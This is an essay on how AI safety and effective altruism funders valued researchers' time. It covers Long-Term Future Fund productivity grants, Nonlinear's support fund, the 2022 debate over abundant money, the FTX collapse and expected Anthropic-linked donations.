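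In AI safety, the evidence is a single student's case. The Long-Term Future Fund, which funds people working on AI risk and other long-term dangers, gave Gabriel Mukobi $40,680 towards tuition for a master's degree at Stanford. In the fund's report on its grants up to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues write that he spent more time on coursework and research instead of taking part-time jobs. He produced several publications, got into four of the six PhD programmes he applied to, finished in March instead of June, and didn't need the whole grant.

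This is almost exactly what Xu hoped money would do for a promising student. The grant probably converted into productive hours at a high rate, because it replaced paid work with study Mukobi already wanted to do. But the fund chose him for his excellent record, and he might have published and won those PhD places while working part-time. His early graduation, which saved him about three months, is easier to credit to the money.

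## How paying for productivity became a norm in AI safety, and the case against it

A student who borrows to pay for a tutor, as Xu suggested, risks their own money. If their career disappoints, they still have to repay the loan, so they have good reason to be realistic about what their time will be worth. A grant moves that risk to the funder. It is also harder to justify, because the money must do more good than anything else the funder could have bought with it.

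For a funder, the price of an hour is therefore a ratio:

hourly value = good done by one more hour ÷ good done by one more dollar

If an extra hour of someone's research does as much good as $100 spent on the funder's next-best project, the funder should pay up to $100 for it. That limit rises as the researcher gets better, which was Xu's subject, and when a cause has more money than good projects to spend it on. If the next dollar does half as much good as before, the same hour is worth $200.

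### What the funders bought

The Long-Term Future Fund, which later paid for Mukobi's degree, was already making grants to increase productivity in 2021. *December 2021: Long-Term Future Fund Grants*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, lists three such grants from the second half of that year. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who evaluated grants for the fund, handled all three.

An anonymous AI safety researcher received $30,000 to free up time for technical work. David Reber, a PhD student at Columbia University, received $20,000 for nine and a half months of "strategic outsourcing", so he could read up on AI safety and find mentors. Adam Shimi, an independent researcher already on a grant from the fund, received another $17,355 because he was short of money and thought some slack would help him get more done.

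Explaining the first grant, Hubinger wrote that many people doing good work in the field were investing too little in their own productivity. He published no estimate of how many hours the money would free, but another grant in the same report allows a rough comparison. John Wentworth, an established alignment researcher, was to get $50,000 for six months of research, or about $50 an hour at 2,000 hours a year. At that rate, the first grant's $30,000 would buy 600 hours of research. If the anonymous researcher paid $30 for each hour saved and spent half of the saved time on research, the grant would produce 500 hours of research.

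On those assumptions, the productivity grant is the better buy only if the researcher's hours are worth more than Wentworth's or the fund has no more applicants like Wentworth to support. The second was a real possibility. The fund approved 54% of the applications that it didn't reject at first glance, and it had sought money from larger funders so that it could make every grant it thought good enough. The three productivity grants came to about 3% of its spending.

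Hubinger decided against paying to release Reber from teaching, because teaching was probably useful to Reber at that stage and the value of Reber's own research was still uncertain. This fits Xu's argument well, since much of the value of an hour early in a career comes from what the person learns.

The fund's largest grant to a young person in that round was $250,000, nearly four times the three productivity grants combined. It paid for a student in Belgium, who hoped to work on preventing biological catastrophes, to take a four-year degree at the University of California San Diego. Without the grant, he expected either to work for a few years first or to take out a large loan. The grant therefore either brought his career forward by years or mostly spared him debt. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, thought a good university would probably increase his impact, but she worried that paying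 for undergraduate degrees was unusually likely to attract people who only pretended to care about the cause.

Other funders tried to make it easier to hire help. In January 2022 Open Philanthropy, a large foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a $15,000 grant to the Nonlinear Fund, which was setting up an agency to hire personal assistants for people in effective altruism. An agency can take over the search for an assistant, though the client still has to explain each task.

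Nonlinear also ran the *Nonlinear Support Fund* for people working in AI safety. It paid for books, classes, therapy, childcare and consultants. Applicants qualified if their employer did not already cover the service. For therapy or childcare, they also had to earn less than $100,000. The fund covered consultants who advised people on working better, but not contractors who would do the work for them. Apart from childcare, the fund mostly raised people's output per hour and did little to buy them more hours.

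Nonlinear paid qualifying applicants in the order they applied. Hubinger had judged whether each researcher's work deserved more time, whereas Nonlinear assumed that a coach was worth the price for anyone in the field. This approach saves the funder's time too, but the funder doesn't compare coaching with other uses of the money.

### How much of this came from Xu

Xu's essay may not have prompted the Long-Term Future Fund's grants. Xu posted it on October 18, 2021, and the fund paid the grants at various times between July and December, so some of them may have come first. Hubinger doesn't cite Xu in explaining them. His reasoning also works without the experience curve, since a researcher whose time is already valuable can underspend on productivity however little they have left to learn.

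Two weeks after Xu's essay appeared, Bradshaw (2021) asked EA Forum readers, *What are your favourite ways to buy time?* He wrote that he had long liked buying time in principle but had only recently started looking for new ways to do it. He doesn't say what prompted the search. One reader recommended a hotel across the street from a conference, another had cleaners flatten the delivery boxes, and a third paid someone to wait in line for prescriptions.

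In an April 2022 forum post, Akash wrote that effective altruists and rationalists often talked about trading time and money. Akash gives the example of a woman who values her time at $50 an hour. Xu used the same figure, but Akash doesn't mention Xu, and the rule was already at least ten years old. Akash also suggested trading less valuable hours for more valuable ones, for example by doing chores before a conference, where an hour of networking seemed at least three times as valuable as usual.

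One EA Forum user responded directly to Xu's essay, calling it excellent but arguing that its reasoning fails for household chores. Someone who solves problems in the back of their mind while sweeping, or who needs the break, gains less than an hour of work from each hour of sweeping they skip. Someone who works to deadlines may just slow down when they have more time. The user concluded that paying for cleaners and taxis makes sense for people who find chores exhausting or whose output depends on hours at a desk, and that everyone else should give the money away. The user suspected that people who recommend skipping chores reason much as Xu does, but offered no evidence that they got the idea from him.

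Xu and the funders therefore shared reasoning that was already common around them. The grant reports don't show that his essay led to a grant.

### Cheap money, expensive hours

A better-documented cause is the sudden growth in funding. *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a December 2025 post by the forum user jenn, lists the popular posts in which effective altruists argued about the new money in the spring of 2022, including posts by William MacAskill, George Rosenfeld and Ben Kuhn.

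MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement, recalled that its first rented office, in 2013, was a badly lit basement room under an estate agent's, where a dozen people ate baguettes and hummus every day. Starting salaries were £15,000. By May 2022 Open Philanthropy could draw on about $14 billion from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had an estimated $24 billion and planned to give nearly all of it away. MacAskill calculated that the movement would have to find good uses for about $2 billion a year just to spend the returns on its wealth.

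MacAskill concluded that frugality had become less valuable and saving time more valuable. This follows from the funder's ratio, because a researcher's hour did as much good as before but the next dollar seemed to do less, so each hour was worth more dollars. He also thought that people might be too cautious, because they would notice wasted money more readily than good projects that nobody attempted.

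MacAskill did not think all spending was justified. FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, had rejected more than 95% of applications in its recent open call, and he wanted people to treat spending with moral seriousness. He also warned that the movement's funding could shrink a lot, especially if FTX crashed.

### Appearances and motives

Rosenfeld, writing a month before MacAskill, thought most of the new spending was probably worthwhile, but he worried about how it looked. People kept asking him whether flying students across the Atlantic, or putting them up in an Airbnb for a weekend, was the most effective use of charitable money. Some of the doubters were committed members who might otherwise have become more involved.

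Rosenfeld's second worry was that the money would distort people's thinking. A first-year student who could get free trips, free dinners and a paid organising role had little reason to look hard for flaws in the ideas behind them. He had met organisers who weren't convinced that the long-term future should take priority but followed the money anyway. Anyone who sets a price on their own time faces the same temptation, since a high estimate justifies a more comfortable life.

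Rosenfeld also wanted people to consider what else the money could do. By his figures, every $5,000 or so spent on speculative long-term projects could have saved a life, so Hubinger's $30,000 grant had to do more good than saving six people. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone may well believe that a few hundred hours of good safety research does more good than that, but they should have to say so. Rosenfeld accepted that paying to save time is often right, and he proposed only that people choose cheaper hotels and book flights further ahead.

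Several readers replied that frugality also does harm. One was put off by the movement's reluctance to spend money, because people who believed their own cost-benefit calculations would have acted on them. Another, who did hiring, heard more candidates ask why such important work didn't pay above the market rate than why it paid so well. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, pointed to people who earn over $50 an hour and still won't hire a cleaner, and to others who burn out from guilt about spending. Frugality also drives away people with children or without family money. But Todd agreed that the movement had lost something, because living cheaply had been a hard-to-fake sign of altruism.

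The best numbers in the debate came from a retreat that Harvard's student group ran that spring. The organisers asked attendees how uncomfortable the spending had made them feel, on a scale from 1 to 10. Eighteen people answered. The average was 3.1, and the most common answer was 1. Nobody suggested spending less when asked what to improve. The one person who answered 9 praised the arrangements and asked for daily Covid tests, so they may have read the scale backwards.

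As the organiser admitted, everyone surveyed had chosen to attend an all-expenses-paid retreat. Students who found the idea distasteful would have stayed at home. The survey is decent evidence that the spending didn't upset attendees, but it can't measure how many people the spending put off, which was Rosenfeld's concern.

A blunter critic, commenting on a forum, dismissed at least 95% of arguments that frugality would harm a person's work, and thought people should admit that they simply didn't want to make the sacrifice. Another commenter replied that many effective altruists make the opposite mistake and undervalue their time to look humble and dedicated. Both commenters could easily be right about different people.

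### People who come for the money

Kuhn thought these critics had missed the largest risk. Rosenfeld worried that sincere people would fool themselves, while Kuhn worried about people who had never been sincere. If such people only took half of the money, the movement would lose half of its effect. Kuhn expected them to do more harm than that by seeking power, hiding bad results and making life unpleasant for everyone else until the honest people left. He had in mind large companies in which managers who care mostly about promotion gradually displace those who care about the work.

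He acknowledged that he had little direct evidence. He had heard of people saying that the right words would get you free things, and had spoken to one well-funded person who admitted that their case was weak by the donor's own standards. Commenters replied that newcomers might win a first grant that way but would need results to get another. One commenter asked for an example of an AI safety organisation that had lost funding over poor results, and another could name only one publicly. A third argued that scarcity can also reward pretence, because everyone has to rehearse if only the very best applicants get in.

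Productivity grants are easy to abuse because a funder can read a finished paper but can't easily tell whether a coach made it 5% better. Hubinger guarded against this by choosing people whose work he or the fund already knew. A first-come scheme has much less protection, although paying for a specific service, such as therapy, limits what a dishonest applicant can gain.

Even honest people behave differently when someone else pays. In *Why Wasting EA Money is Bad*, Arel (2022) describes travelling to a conference in September 2022 and considering an Uber to the airport instead of the much cheaper train, because the movement would reimburse him. He caught himself and called it "a sketchy line of logic". Xu's rule works because the buyer compares the time saved with the price, but for a traveller who pays nothing, a taxi is worth taking even if it saves only one minute.

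### What the FTX collapse changed

FTX collapsed two months later, in November 2022, amid a fraud that cost Bankman-Fried his fortune. He had accounted for nearly two-thirds of the $38 billion that MacAskill attributed to the two largest sources. By MacAskill's reasoning, an hour of research should then have been worth fewer dollars, because more good projects lacked funding.

The Future Fund had awarded perhaps $150 million to $200 million, according to a commenter on jenn's post. Some organisations returned money voluntarily and others did so in settlements. For a while, an FTX grant carried some of the risk of a loan, because a researcher who had already spent it on assistants and taxis might have to repay it and couldn't turn the time saved back into money.

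Jenn complains that the debate over whether abundant money was harming the community ended before anyone had settled it, because the collapse had wiped out the money. Paying for productivity continued on a smaller scale. In March 2024, Nonlinear was still offering AI safety workers a personal development budget for coaching, therapy, tutors and software, according to a notice atury posted on the EA Forum.

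### The money comes back

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026, though not for lack of donors. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that its managers had other work they thought more valuable, and that many other funders now made similar grants. The fund planned to give about $2.8 million of its remaining money to existing applicants and other long-term projects, and about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The managers also found that some of their favourite grants, including those to individuals, created legal trouble for the charity that housed the fund. Grants to free up a researcher's time could raise the same problem because they go to individuals, although the successor can still make them.

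Far larger sums were on the way. *Preparing for a Flush Future*, a forum post responding to jenn's, notes that many of Anthropic's founders and early employees had pledged to donate much of their equity, and that the company had offered to add three dollars to each dollar early staff gave. Anthropic was rumoured to be worth $350 billion when the post appeared. According to a summary in the March 2026 post *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, the founders had pledged 80% of their wealth to charity. A $6 billion tender offer (an organised purchase of existing shares) and a planned stock market listing were turning shares into money that their owners could donate.

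*Preparing for a Flush Future* guesses that if a cause's funding doubles, its next project might do only half as much good per dollar. In that case a funder should pay twice as much to save a researcher's hour, which strengthens MacAskill's argument.

In *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, Abraham Rowe (2026) wrote that he was having the same feelings as six months before FTX collapsed. He had been offered jobs that paid far more than he needed and had no clear benefit for the world. He did not think Anthropic was another FTX, but he distrusted how often the comfortable choice now also seemed to be the most impactful one.

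In the discussion that followed, Marcus Abramovitch wrote that people in AI safety often spent money "sort of recklessly", because they had it rather than because they needed something. James Özden granted that people can often justify large purchases that make them more productive, but said that such purchases, like a $2,000 coffee table, still made him uneasy. If the owner's time is worth $100 an hour, the table has to add twenty hours of work to pay for itself.

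David Denkenberger questioned whether money had run out of good uses. He estimated that thousands of well-qualified people had failed to find a job in the movement, and that each post drew roughly 30 to 300 applicants. The movement could also spend huge sums on cash for poor families and stockpiles of protective equipment without needing more of its own labour. If he is right, the next dollar still does a lot of good and the price of a researcher's hour should stay modest. Xu's view that useful people are scarcer than money is consistent with so many applicants only if most of them are much less useful than the researchers already at work.

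Pursuing the new money also takes time away from research, and courting donors is harder to delegate than chores like laundry. In *Incoming money, integrity, and collective action problems*, ElliotTep (2026) worried that every charity would pitch Anthropic's staff directly and that some would be less than honest. Rowe already knew many people who spent more time trying to influence those staff than working out how to do good.

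Abramovitch didn't want safety workers to live in poverty. He suggested that they could be well paid and still show commitment by working longer hours, sacrificing time instead of money. He also told people with new money and influence to explain their spending to someone they had trusted before they had either, and who had no reason to agree with them.
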